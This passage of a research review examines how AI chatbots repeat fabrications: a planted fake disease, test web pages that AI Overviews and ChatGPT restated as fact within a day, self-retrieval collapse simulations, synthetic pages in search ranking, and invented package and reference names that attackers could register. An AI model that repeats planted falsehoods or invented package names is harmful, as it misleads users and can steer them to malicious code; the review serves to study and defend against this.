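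That sentence is more misleading than the preprint itself, because the preprint's jokes are hard to miss and the *Cureus* paper contains none of them. The claim also comes straight after a discussion of screen time, which the researchers had found to be higher in patients with more severe dark circles. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it by name. That is plausible, but she did not compare chatbot answers from before and after the paper appeared.

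The journal withdrew the paper on 30 March 2026, after *Nature* contacted it. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), attributes the decision to three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", and records that the paper's authors disagree. It does not name the disease, so a search for "bixonimania" could find a surviving copy of the paper but miss the notice.

By then the chatbots' answers had become more cautious, though not reliably so. In March 2026 ChatGPT told *Nature* that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that when asked again a few days later, it said the disease was real. La Nación quotes later answers in which Copilot described bixonimania as not yet a widely recognized diagnosis and Perplexity called it an emerging term. Both answers sound careful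 but imply that doctors may come to recognize the disease. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information.

### Live search or training data?

Osmanovic Thunström attributes much of the result to training data, particularly Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that developers use to train models. She also mentions that chatbots now retrieve information from the web in real time. The two routes need different remedies. A search engine can drop a false page from its index, but a model that learned the claim in training may keep repeating it after the page is gone.

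The dates suggest that at least one answer came from live search. KevinMD dates Copilot's reply to 13 April 2024, about four weeks after the first blog post appeared. That is very little time to collect a page, train a model on it and release the model, whereas Copilot could search the web through Bing. If Copilot did use a source, it was probably a blog post, because the first preprint did not appear until 26 April. (KevinMD dates the paper to 15 March, which is close to the date of the blog post.)

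A chatbot that describes bixonimania as real may not have retrieved a false page at all. Copilot's sentence contains nothing specific to bixonimania, and a model could write it about almost any unfamiliar medical name that a user presented as real. Gemini's answer is better evidence of a source because it mentions blue light, which the name doesn't suggest, although the user's question might have. By 2026 a model could have learned about the disease in training from the blog posts, the preprints or the *Cureus* paper, so the date of an answer no longer helps show whether it came from a search. ChatGPT's reversal within days has several possible explanations, including chance in sampling and a second search that returned different pages. Testing whether search produced these answers would require asking the same version of a model the same question repeatedly, with search on and off. The press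 accounts name products without model versions and do not record which answers followed a search.

Two tests from early 2026 give much clearer evidence of live retrieval. Ray published an article on her own site about a made-up Google update, claiming that Google had approved it "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews presented both the update and the pizza detail as fact, and linked them to Google's real problems with pizza questions in 2024. ChatGPT also repeated the story, but with a warning that it did not match Google's official announcements. The story appeared too quickly to have come from training, and the pizza detail traces it to Ray's page, since no other site had made the claim.

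In the other test, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page about an invented hot-dog-eating championship for technology journalists, naming himself the winner. Futurism reports that Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT all repeated the claim within 24 hours, but Anthropic's Claude did not. One incident cannot show whether Claude treated the page as unreliable or never retrieved it.

### When a model retrieves its own answers

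Ray's theory includes a loop in which models answer from pages that models wrote. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026), of the marketing firm Graphite Growth, simulated an extreme form of this loop by giving a model articles based on its own earlier answers. The study, published in August, used GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Chat (the version then in ChatGPT), Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models answered from supplied text, without live search.

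Each simulation began with a question and the pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for it in January 2026. In every round the model wrote ten answers from the pages in its prompt, then expanded one or more of them into articles without changing the substance. Druck and Smith call these articles self-authored references, and they fed them back in three ways:

- In Replace All, self-authored articles took the place of every page after each round.
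- In Replace One, one self-authored article took the place of one original page per round.
- In Search, one self-authored article per round joined a pool that still held all the original pages, and a retriever chose the ten most relevant passages.

Most of the questions asked for a comparison of named things, such as the best streamers on the video site Twitch. Druck and Smith counted the answers to these as collapsed when all ten named exactly the same things. Other questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, have no list to compare, so they sampled ten pairs of answers and counted the round as collapsed when GPT-5.2 judged every pair to be paraphrases.

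| Simulation | Model | Comparison questions collapsed, start to end | Other questions collapsed, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% to 88% | 30% to 91% |
| Replace One | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% to 88% | 21% to 95% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 Chat | 2% to 77% | 32% to 75% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 | 7% to 74% | 8% to 83% |
| Replace One | Gemini 3 Pro | 3% to 80% | 7% to 69% |
| Replace One | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% to 92% | 11% to 98% |

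Of 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6 percent) ended in collapse. About 8 percent already met the definition of collapse at the start, before the model had retrieved anything it had written. When Druck and Smith ran the procedure without adding the model's own articles, the answers did not collapse.

Ordinary sampling explains part of this. In ten rolls of a fair die, at least one of the six faces fails to appear about 73 percent of the time. Anyone who then reweighted the die to match those ten rolls would never see the missing face again. Similarly, a streamer whom the model happens to leave out of an article becomes less likely to appear in the next round's answers. After five rounds of the Twitch example, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. One who had started in half of them now appeared in all. Nine repeats of the simulation ended with different sets of streamers,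 so chance played a large part in which answer became fixed.

Collapse happens faster than sampling alone would explain. In Replace One, a single self-authored article raised the share of collapsed comparison questions from 3 to 22.8 percent, and replacing every page raised it only to 28.7 percent. The model also cited its own articles at a rate of 38.9 percent, against 9.4 percent for original pages that a detector classified as AI-generated and 7.4 percent for those it classified as human-written.

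Some of that preference is reasonable, since the articles answered the exact question and most of the original pages did not. Druck and Smith therefore had GPT-5.2 score every page on eight qualities, including relevance and directness. With those scores held constant, being written by the model itself still added about 26 percentage points to a page's citation rate, while AI authorship in general added nothing. They suggest that models are biased toward their own work, but acknowledge that they cannot tell whether style or content causes this. Content could matter because an article that already combines the other pages as the model would is easy to cite, whoever wrote it.

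The study measured how similar answers were, not whether they were false. Druck and Smith left out questions with one correct answer, because agreement on those is desirable, and GPT-5.2 rated the self-authored articles as accurate as the originals. Still, the same process could turn an occasional fabrication into a recurring one. If a model gives a particular wrong date in one answer out of ten, and someone publishes that answer, every later run that retrieves it will have the wrong date in its evidence. No one has run the simulation on factual questions to see how often this would happen.

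### How ranking methods respond to synthetic pages

A false page affects a search-augmented model only if the search engine ranks it high enough to retrieve. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) tested this in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, using 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a standard collection of search queries with reference answers. They gathered ten web pages per question through Google, then added synthetic pages one at a time until these made up two-thirds of the pool.

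They did this with two kinds of page. Well-made synthetic pages combined material from the original pages, much as a content farm might. Misleading pages contained plausible but wrong names and numbers. GPT-5-mini, acting as judge, found the correct answer in 51.7 percent of the original pages, 66.8 percent of the well-made ones and 38.4 percent of the misleading ones. For each kind, Yu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the top ten pages. One was BM25, a long-established formula that scores a page by the query words it contains. The other was to have a small language model, GPT-5-nano, read and rank the pages. GPT-5-nano also wrote the final answers.

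| Added pages | Ranking method | Share of top ten when half the pool is synthetic | Share of top ten when two-thirds is synthetic | Share of citations at the end | Answer accuracy, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-made | BM25 | 68.1% | 81.0% | 87.0% | 68.2% to 67.7% |
| Well-made | GPT-5-nano | 76.0% | 80.0% | 81.7% | 68.4% to 70.2% |
| Misleading | BM25 | 24.3% | 19.0% | 0.5% | 68.2% to 65.6% |
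| Misleading | GPT-5-nano | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0% | 68.4% to 67.9% |

Both methods favored the well-made synthetic pages, which filled about 80 percent of the top ten when they were 67 percent of the pool. Yu and colleagues write that the language model favored them more than BM25 did throughout, but by the last round BM25 favored them slightly more. Accuracy stayed almost the same, so someone who monitored only the answers would not have noticed that most of the evidence had changed or that many of the pages now repeated one another.

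BM25 ranked many of the misleading pages in the top ten, while the language model excluded nearly all of them. The experiment can't show whether the language model detected the falsehoods. Yu and colleagues wrote the misleading pages without using the original ones, so those pages may also have been less relevant or less informative. The language model might rank a well-written page with a single false date much higher.

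When BM25 retrieved misleading pages, the model that wrote the answers hardly ever cited them. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on 1,000 questions, and part of that drop could be chance. Uncited pages may also influence an answer, so the low citation rate does not prove that the model ignored the misleading ones.

### From simulations to the live web

Neither study shows that collapse is under way on the live web. In Druck and Smith's simulations, the model's articles were the only new content, and two of the three designs guaranteed that the model would retrieve them. Real search engines may filter duplicates or spam, and people ask different questions of different models. Yu and colleagues used a stored set of pages and small, cheap models, and they too call for tests on the live web.

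Some of the conditions are already in place, however. Druck and Smith ran the pages that ChatGPT cited for their questions through GPTZero, a detector of AI-written text. It classified 38.9 percent as wholly or partly AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7 percent in June. Such detectors make mistakes, and the figures apply mainly to questions that interest marketers. They are also somewhat reassuring, because few of the comparison questions had collapsed at the start, even though about two-fifths of the pages had already been classified this way. The researchers could not determine how many of those pages were written by the same model that retrieved them.

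The live incidents also involved fewer competing pages than the simulations. Yu and colleagues added synthetic pages to subjects the web already covered well. Bixonimania, the pizza story and the hot-dog championship had no accurate pages to compete with, so a single false source could be enough to produce a false answer. Google calls such gaps "data voids" and told the BBC that it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing in those cases. In May 2026 it also extended its spam policies to cover AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational search.

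A true page can fill a gap in the available information as easily as a false one. Bixonimania now has a Wikipedia article that describes it as made up, and several chatbots began to give corrected answers after *Nature* published its report.

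## Which fabrications repeat across runs and models

A fabrication can recur even without a false page for a model to copy, because the model may be strongly biased toward one wrong answer. Nearly all the research on such repetition tested models without web search, so it shows what they repeat from training alone. The main exception is a 2026 study of add-ons for AI agents, in which most of the systems could search the web.

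### How probability turns into repetition

Suppose a model produces a certain fabrication with probability *p* each time it answers a certain prompt. If the runs are independent, the fabrication appears in all *n* of them with probability pⁿ, and in at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For ten runs, the formulas give:

| Probability in one run | Average appearances in ten runs | Chance of appearing in all ten | Chance of appearing at least once |
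|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 1 | almost 0% | 65% |

A fabrication that half of all users would see will almost never appear in all ten of ten runs, so a study that counts only fabrications repeated in every run will miss some very common errors.

The probability *p* of a fabrication is specific to one model, one prompt and one group of settings. Recurrence across runs depends only on *p*. To recur across prompts, a fabrication has to be fairly likely in the answer to each question. Recurrence across models depends on each model's own probability. If one model produces a fabrication with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2, both will produce it in 18 percent of paired runs. Two models that learned from the same web pages may both be likely to make the same error.

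A study that runs each prompt once can detect fabrications that recur across prompts and models, but not across runs. Errors repeated within one conversation do not count as recurrence across runs, since a model can copy a wrong reference from its own earlier reply.

### Invented names in code

Programmers download packages of ready-made code by name from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Models that write code sometimes refer to packages that don't exist. This is a security risk because an attacker could register a nonexistent package name that models repeatedly generate and publish malicious code under it.

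In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024, presented at USENIX Security 2025), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 without web search. To see whether invented package names recur, they took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each prompt ten more times. This test covered only Python and four models, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek Coder 6.7B. The original name came back more than once for 58 percent of the prompts, including 43 percent for which it came back in all ten runs. It came back exactly once for about 3 percent and never for 39 percent.

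No single value of *p* could produce that pattern. A *p* of about 0.92 would make 43 percent of names return every time, but then practically every name would return at least once. For 39 percent never to return, *p* would have to be about 0.09. The sample must have contained some names that the models produced almost every time and others that had appeared largely by chance.

These shares apply to names that have already appeared once, not to every name a model might invent. The selection favored names that repeat, because a name with a probability of 0.9 is nine times as likely to appear in a first run as a name with a probability of 0.1. This is the right sample for estimating whether an invented name that one user has just received will also appear for the next user.

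Low temperature may also have raised the share of perfect repeats. For their main tests, Spracklen and colleagues listed a temperature of 0.7 for writing code and 0.01 for asking a model which packages the code or task required. A token whose raw score is 0.05 higher than another's is about 1.07 times as likely to be chosen at 0.7 and about 148 times as likely at 0.01. If the repeat test kept those settings, some names that returned ten times may have been only slightly favored, and chatbot users at an ordinary temperature would see them less often.

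Another of their experiments suggests that many invented names were nonetheless likely outputs. When they restricted sampling to the models' more probable tokens, the rate of invention rose slightly. It should have fallen if invented names came mostly from unlucky draws of improbable tokens.

All of these models are now obsolete. In July 2026, Yuan, Guo and colleagues published a newer test of repetition, *Skills That Don't Exist*. It concerns skills, small files of instructions that teach an AI agent to do a task and that users install by name. They ran 500 prompts ten times each on seven configurations, most of them from a group with web search enabled. For each prompt and configuration, they counted how often the most common invented name appeared.

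With search available, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated its most common invented name in an average of 7.8 out of ten runs, and in all ten runs in 53 percent of cases. If every name had a 0.78 probability of appearing in each run, only about 8 percent would appear in all ten. As in the 2024 test, many names must have been almost certain to appear, while others appeared much less consistently.

The open-weight models, which anyone can download, produced their most common invented name in only 1.5 to 2.0 of ten runs. The lowest possible count is one, since a name has to appear to be counted. These models invented many names but seldom repeated the same one, so being short does not by itself make an invented name stable. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable because Spracklen and colleagues chose the name before the ten runs, whereas Yuan and colleagues chose the most frequent name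 afterward, which favors higher counts.

### Names that several models invent

Most invented names are unique to one model. Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models and found that 81 percent of distinct invented package names appeared in the output of only one model. Yuan and colleagues found that 92.8 percent of invented skill names appeared in only one of 12 configurations. A name that appeared in several configurations did not necessarily come from several models, because three of the configurations used GPT-5.4-mini and two used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in different software.

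Nonexistent skill names that appeared in at least two configurations made up 15.3 percent of all recommendations of nonexistent skills, about double their share of distinct names. Counting each name once therefore understates how often users encounter these shared names.

This effect is much larger in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), a study of newer models. Churilov gave the 2024 study's prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, which produced 199,840 answers without retrieval between 22 and 28 April 2026. In the fourth version of the paper, from November, Churilov checked the package names against the live registries and judged whether each had existed when the model wrote it.

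The share of package mentions that were invented names ranged from 3.63 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. In the 2024 study, the averages were 5.2 percent for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open ones. The newer open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.80 percent, close to its commercial competitors. However, the prompts had been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them.

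Most of the 2,282 distinct package names that the five models invented were rare and came from only one or a few models, but all five models invented the same 104. Those 104 names are less than 5 percent of the total but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of nonexistent packages, or 42 percent. They averaged about 26 mentions each across the five models, while the other names averaged fewer than two. One answer can mention a name more than once, so 26 mentions do not necessarily mean 26 answers.

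Churilov also compared the models in pairs using Jaccard overlap, the number of names that two sets share divided by the number of distinct names in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini shared 344 of their combined 1,005 distinct invented names. This overlap of 0.342 was the highest of any pair, and the average was 0.219. Two models from the same company do not necessarily invent similar names. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an overlap of only 0.176, the second lowest.

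Each model answered each prompt only once, so these figures don't measure how often a model would repeat a name if given the same prompt again. Shared names may be especially stable, since if five models each produce a name in one try, several of them probably produce it often. But the study did not test this, and models could also share a name because it has a modest chance of appearing under each of hundreds of prompts.

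Churilov suggests two reasons why models invent the same package names. Tutorials and forum posts may refer to a real package by an informal name, and every developer's model then learns that name from the same pages. Models may also extend a naming convention to cases where it doesn't apply. More than half of the 104 names differ from a registered package's name by a single character, which fits both explanations. Neither has been tested directly. Researchers could search a model's training data for the invented names, but most developers keep that data private.

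### Why checking errors look like recurring fabrications

Python programmers install some packages under one name and import them under another. For example, they install scikit-learn but write "import sklearn". Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted some of these import names as fabrications, even though the code was correct. This problem affects all studies of this kind.

Removing the correct names that had been mistaken for fabrications hardly changed the full list of candidates but had a large effect on the list shared by all five models. In the earlier data, these names made up about 2 percent of all Python candidates, but 26 of the 121 (21 percent) that all five models seemed to have invented. The models agreed on these names because they were correct, and correct answers recur much more than wrong ones. A correct answer mistaken for a fabrication is therefore likely to be among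 the most stable "fabrications" in the study.

Fabrications can look less stable than they are if a checker mistakes varied descriptions of real things for separate fabrications. This is a concern in research on scholarly references, where a model can describe one paper in many slightly different ways.

### References that appear once and references that return

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, March 2026) reports an audit of references from ten models without retrieval: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and Mistral Small 3. Each model answered every prompt three times, and the prompts covered structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI.

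References that appeared in only one of the three runs matched a real publication 28.6 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent for those that appeared in at least two. The match rate also rose with the number of models that produced a reference, from 16.5 percent for one model to 87.4 percent for two and 95.6 percent for three or more. Naser concludes that real references are stable while fabricated ones vary from run to run, and recommends repetition as a low-effort filter.

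The direction of the result is plausible, but the size of the gap depends on how Naser decided that a reference was real. The software searched three databases of publications and gave the best match a score from 0 to 100:

score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement.

Title similarity is the Jaccard overlap of the words in the two titles. A score of at least 80 counted as a confirmed match and a score from 65 to 79 as a probable match, but probable matches counted as hallucinated in the main results.

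A model may cite a real paper with the right authors and year but leave out the subtitle. If the full title has 12 different words and the last five are the subtitle, the title similarity is 7/12, or 0.58, so the score is 35 + 20 + 20 = 75. Under the main standard, that reference counts as a hallucination, even though any reader could find the paper.

Of the references that Naser counted as hallucinated, 58.3 percent were probable matches. GPT-4.1-mini, using web search, checked 75 probable matches and classified 71 as real. Counting all probable matches as real lowers the range of hallucination rates across models from 11.4–56.8 percent to 9.3–23.8 percent. Over all 69,557 references, the rate falls from about 42 to 17 percent.

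Naser did not recalculate the repetition figures with the looser threshold, but a rough estimate is possible. If 58.3 percent of the unmatched references in each group were real, the share of real references would rise from 28.6 to about 70 percent among those seen once, and from 88.9 to about 95 percent among those seen at least twice. The gap would shrink from 60 percentage points to about 25. It might shrink further, because if a model shortens a real paper's title differently each time, that paper can be counted as several unmatched references that each appeared once.

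Some of the prompts also told the model to choose from a supplied list of candidate papers. Models that choose from the same list will naturally repeat the same real papers. Naser does not report repetition and agreement separately for prompts without a list, so the reported figures may overstate how well models recall real papers from memory.

Even if the percentages are accurate, they give the chance that a repeated reference is real, not the chance that a fabricated reference repeats. The second figure depends on the share of distinct references that repeated, which Naser does not give. If it was half, then of every 200 distinct references, 100 would have repeated, with 11 of them unmatched, and 100 would have appeared once, with 71 unmatched. About 13 percent of the unmatched references would then have repeated, compared with about three-quarters of the matched ones. If only a fifth of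 all references had repeated, the shares would be about 4 percent of the unmatched references and 44 percent of the matched ones.

On either assumption, unmatched references repeat much less often than matched ones, but some do repeat. A filter that keeps only repeated references would let those through. It would also miss self-consistent errors, which a model makes in every sample, and discard many real papers that appeared only once.

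### Do models reinvent references already in print?

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 50 passages from published biomedical papers, each with one apparently fabricated reference. They removed it and asked 26 models, without web search, to supply the missing reference. The tests took place in April and July 2026 and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. If the passage itself steered models toward a particular fabrication, some of them should have reproduced the published one.

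The models' references almost never matched the printed ones. The titles had an average similarity of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the identifiers (the numbers that databases use to locate a paper) agreed in 0.1 percent of cases. The similarity measure compares sequences of characters, so even unrelated English titles usually score above zero. Topaz and colleagues required a score of at least 0.90 to consider two titles a possible match.

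The similarity is low partly because some models supplied real papers instead of fabricated ones. But Topaz and colleagues found that even when models fabricated a reference, it generally differed from the printed one. This is good evidence that a passage does not determine which reference a model will invent. It is weaker evidence about recurrence across runs, because nobody knows which models, if any, wrote the printed references or what prompts their users gave them. Topaz and colleagues ran their prompts repeatedly, but they report how often the models fabricated, not how often the same invented title recurred.

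An identical false reference in many papers is therefore more likely to have spread by copying. *GhostCite* (2026), an analysis of citations in computer science papers, found one invalid reference in 16 papers at three AI conferences. As with copied web pages, the error may have arisen fewer than 16 times. In one case, the study traced a reference with incorrect details from a prominent paper to later papers that had copied it.

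### Prompts that mislead nearly every model

Models can also fail on the same question without inventing the same thing. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, September 2026) tested 17 open-weight models, without web search, on 270 programming requests that no one could properly fulfill. Some requests asked for an algorithm that has been proved impossible, while others told the model to use a package that doesn't exist. The models ranged from CodeLlama 7B, released in 2023, to MiniMax-M3, released in 2026.

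The models fabricated code for 54 percent of the requests. All 17 models did so for 11 requests, and at least 16 did so for 33. If each model had fabricated code independently at its own overall rate, the expected number of requests with 16 or more failures would be about 0.05, so the requests themselves must have strongly affected whether the models fabricated code.

Dasu and colleagues estimate that the identity of the prompt explains 34 percent of the variance in whether an answer is a hallucination, and the identity of the model only 15 percent. The second figure is easy to reproduce. If each answer is scored 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise, the overall rate of 0.54 gives the scores a variance of 0.54 × 0.46, or about 0.248. The failure rates of the 17 models range from 0.23 to 0.90 and have a variance of about 0.036, which is about 15 percent of 0.248. The same calculation using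 the failure rate of each prompt gives the share for prompts.

Chance inflates the share for prompts by a few percentage points, because each prompt's rate is based on only 17 answers, while each model's is based on 270. This effect is too small to change the conclusion that prompts mattered more. Both shares also depend on which models and prompts the researchers chose. If the models had been very similar to each other, the choice of model would have seemed less important, and the same is true of the prompts.

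Whether models accepted something nonexistent depended most on the kind of request. They accepted nonexistent npm packages with plausible, correctly spelled names in 94 percent of cases, but were misled by misspelled names of real packages in only 14 percent. Larger size helped little with plausible names, and the five largest models still accepted nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages in 85 percent of cases. They were much better than small models, however, at recognizing impossible algorithms.

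In most of the requests for nonexistent packages, the researchers had put the invented name into the prompt. When 16 models then wrote code with that name, they made the same mistake but did not independently invent the name. Chatbots that described bixonimania as a real disease when users asked about it by name may have failed in the same way. In Churilov's finding, by contrast, the models supplied the 104 names themselves.

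Dasu and colleagues also took only one answer per prompt from each model, and they set the temperature to zero for all but one model, so they cannot tell whether a prompt that misled 16 models would mislead them in every run. The details a model adds to the planted name, such as a version number or a list of options, may also vary much more between runs than whether it goes along with the request.

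### Why short names may recur more than long references

Models often repeat invented package names word for word, but they seldom seem to repeat invented references that way. One likely reason is that a reference can vary in more ways. This explanation is an inference from how models write text, and none of these studies tested it.

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so a fabrication with many parts is less likely to repeat exactly than one with few, even when each part is equally predictable. Suppose an invented package name has two parts, and the model produces the most likely version of each 90 percent of the time. The most likely name then appears in 0.9², or 81 percent, of runs, and in all of three runs 53 percent of the time. An invented reference has a title, several authors, a journal, a year and perhaps an identifier. If these involve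 15 choices with the same 90 percent probability, the most likely reference appears in 0.9¹⁵, or 21 percent, of runs, and in all of three runs less than 1 percent of the time.

Naming conventions could strengthen the effect. A package name usually describes what the package does in one or two common words, so a prompt about a task leaves few natural choices, whereas the title of an imaginary paper on the same task could take hundreds of forms. Fabricated author lists can also vary widely, because even a small set of surnames can be combined in many ways. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes fabricated references that combine real surnames from a field into author lists that no paper has, and titles that closely paraphrase those of real papers.

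But length cannot be the whole explanation, because real references are just as long and recur much more often. If a paper is cited hundreds of times in the training text, the model gives each correct word a probability close to 100 percent once it has started the title. If that probability were 99 percent at each of 15 choices, the complete reference would appear in 86 percent of runs. A made-up title has no repeated training text to match, so the model has several reasonable ways to continue at almost every step. The results of Topaz and colleagues show both situations within single references. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, the journal was right 97.1 percent of the time, but the author list was right only 51.7 percent of the time. Typically the model gave the correct first author and invented the rest.

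Some details of a partly real reference could recur across runs while others vary. For example, three runs might give the same title and first author but different coauthors each time. A study that compares only titles would count this as a repeat, but one that requires every detail to match would not. Package names don't have this ambiguity, because a single different character makes a different name. Some of the apparent difference in recurrence between package names and references may therefore come from how studies define a match.

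The studies also differ in their models, temperatures and numbers of runs. Open-weight models seldom repeated skill names, which shows how much the choice of model can matter. A proper test would ask the same models for both packages and references at the same temperature, repeat each prompt many times, and record which parts of each invented reference recurred.

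## How changing search results and wording affect repetition

When a model answers without search, the chance that a fabrication recurs depends on the model, the prompt and the settings. Live search adds another source of variation because two runs of the same prompt may retrieve different pages. A falsehood on one of those pages can appear in some answers but not others, even if the model handles each page the same way.

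Let *q* be the probability that a run retrieves a page with a certain falsehood, *a* the probability that the model then repeats it, and *b* the probability that the model produces the same falsehood otherwise. The probability of finding the falsehood in one run is

p = qa + (1 − q)b.

Suppose a search returns the page with probability *q* = 0.6, and the model's answer contains the falsehood with probability *a* = 0.8 when the page is returned and *b* = 0.02 when it isn't. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements. The probability that a run contains the falsehood is then *p* = 0.48 + 0.008 = 0.488. If the page dropped out of the search results, *q* would fall to 0 and *p* to 0.02. When the model readily produces a fabrication from memory, as it does with some made-up package names, *b* is high and removing a page would change little.

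The value of *p* doesn't determine how the falsehood is distributed across runs. If ten runs retrieve their pages independently, the probability that all ten contain it is 0.488¹⁰, or about 0.08 percent. If the runs take place within minutes of each other and the search engine returns the same results to all of them, that probability rises to about 0.6 × 0.8¹⁰, or 6.4 percent, although the average rate is still 48.8 percent. The probability that none of the ten contains it also rises, from 0.1 percent to 33 percent. A quick batch of repeats can therefore make a falsehood look more stable, or much rarer, than it is for people who ask on different days.

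### How much the sources change between runs

In four studies published between September and November 2026, researchers repeatedly asked search systems the same questions. Each study measured how stable the sources or answers were, but none checked whether the answers were true.

Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, tested Reddit Answers, which writes answers from Reddit posts. They submitted 10,000 questions three times each, about five hours apart. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues recorded the pages that ChatGPT retrieved for 80 questions. They ran each question 20 times on both GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant.

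Of the four studies, only *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (Pykälä and Kaski, 2026) tested a deep research agent. Pykälä and Kaski ran a single prompt, about cybersecurity, ten times on 27 April 2026 with Google's deep-research-preview-04-2026. For *Ask Again* (2026), Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer collected 60,000 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July, using 200 prompts that call for a list. They ran each prompt 50 times per product in each of two countries. Nearly all the ChatGPT answers came from GPT-5.5, which could choose whether to search and usually did.

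| System | Runs per question | Items compared | Typical Jaccard overlap between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit Answers, questions from large communities | 3 | Retrieved posts | 0.60 |
| Reddit Answers, questions from small communities | 3 | Retrieved posts | 0.43 |
| ChatGPT, GPT-5.3 Instant | 20 | Retrieved pages | 0.30 |
| ChatGPT, GPT-5.5 Instant | 20 | Retrieved pages | 0.29 |
| Google's deep research agent | 10 | Cited pages | 0.01 |
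| Google's deep research agent | 10 | Named people, groups, products and so on | 0.12 |
| ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity | 50 | Items in the answer list | 0.60 |

If two runs contain equal numbers of items and their Jaccard overlap is *J*, a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of each run's items also appears in the other. At 0.30, a page retrieved in one ChatGPT run has about a 46 percent chance of appearing in another. At 0.01, a page cited in one deep research report has about a 2 percent chance of appearing in the next. A fabrication that depended on one such page would seldom return in a second report, unless other pages contained the same claim or the model also produced it without relying on any page. The true overlap may be somewhat higher, because the agent could have read pages it didn't cite, and Pykälä and Kaski counted the same document at two addresses as two sources.

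Pages also differ widely in how often they recur, which averages don't show. In the ChatGPT study, 41 percent of the pages that GPT-5.3 Instant retrieved for a question appeared in only one of the 20 runs, while 9 percent appeared in at least 14. For GPT-5.5 Instant, the shares were 45 and 8 percent. Similarly, some invented package names recurred almost every time, while others appeared only once. A false page could be anywhere in this range, so the average overlap is a poor guide to *q* for any particular page.

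Jiang and colleagues also found that pages retrieved in many of the other runs were more likely to be cited when they appeared. The link was modest, with an AUROC of 0.62 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.65 for GPT-5.5 Instant. If it holds for false pages, those with a high *q* may also tend to have a high *a*, although a model can cite a page without repeating a particular claim from it.

One reason for the variation is that ChatGPT rewrites the question before searching. In the runs with visible search queries, neither Instant model ever searched for the user's exact words. When the question was in Chinese, about two-thirds of runs used only English queries, so two people asking the same question in Chinese could receive answers based on pages in different languages. GPT-5.4 Thinking, tested on a smaller set of 30 questions, averaged almost 12 queries per run. Running more queries gives the model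 more chances to retrieve both false pages and pages that correct them.

Changes to web pages probably explain little of the variation in citations. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, sent the same questions about consumer products to Perplexity, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Gemini, both daily for nine days and at ten-minute intervals. The citations varied considerably, but the content of the cited pages was largely stable. Sielinski, who works at the company IQRush, therefore attributes most of the variation to the search systems.

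### Do different sources lead to different answers?

Reddit Answers usually produced almost the same text when it retrieved the same posts. For questions from large communities, 41.8 percent of pairs of runs retrieved identical sets of posts, and 89.6 percent of those pairs had nearly identical answers. Among the 8,657 pairs that retrieved different posts, Goyal and colleagues found only one with nearly identical answers. They conclude that essentially all the variation between runs came from retrieval. In the formula, *a* would then be close to 0 or 1 for a given falsehood and set of posts, and whether the falsehood returned would depend almost entirely on *q*.

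This is strong evidence about Reddit Answers, but the posts and text would also match if the system sometimes reused a stored answer. Goyal and colleagues write that it answers each submission afresh, but their results don't rule out occasional reuse. Paired runs tended to retrieve either identical posts or substantially different ones. For large communities, the median overlap among the non-identical pairs was only 0.26. The study also counted text as nearly identical only when similarity was above 0.990. The median similarity across all pairs was 0.91, so answers based on different posts still had much in common and could have shared a false statement.

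Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found a much weaker link between sources and answers. They used rank-biased overlap to compare ordered lists, a score from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to agreement near the top. Pairs of ChatGPT answers to the same prompt scored 0.73 on average. When both runs used the same search query and cited the same websites, the average was only 0.82.

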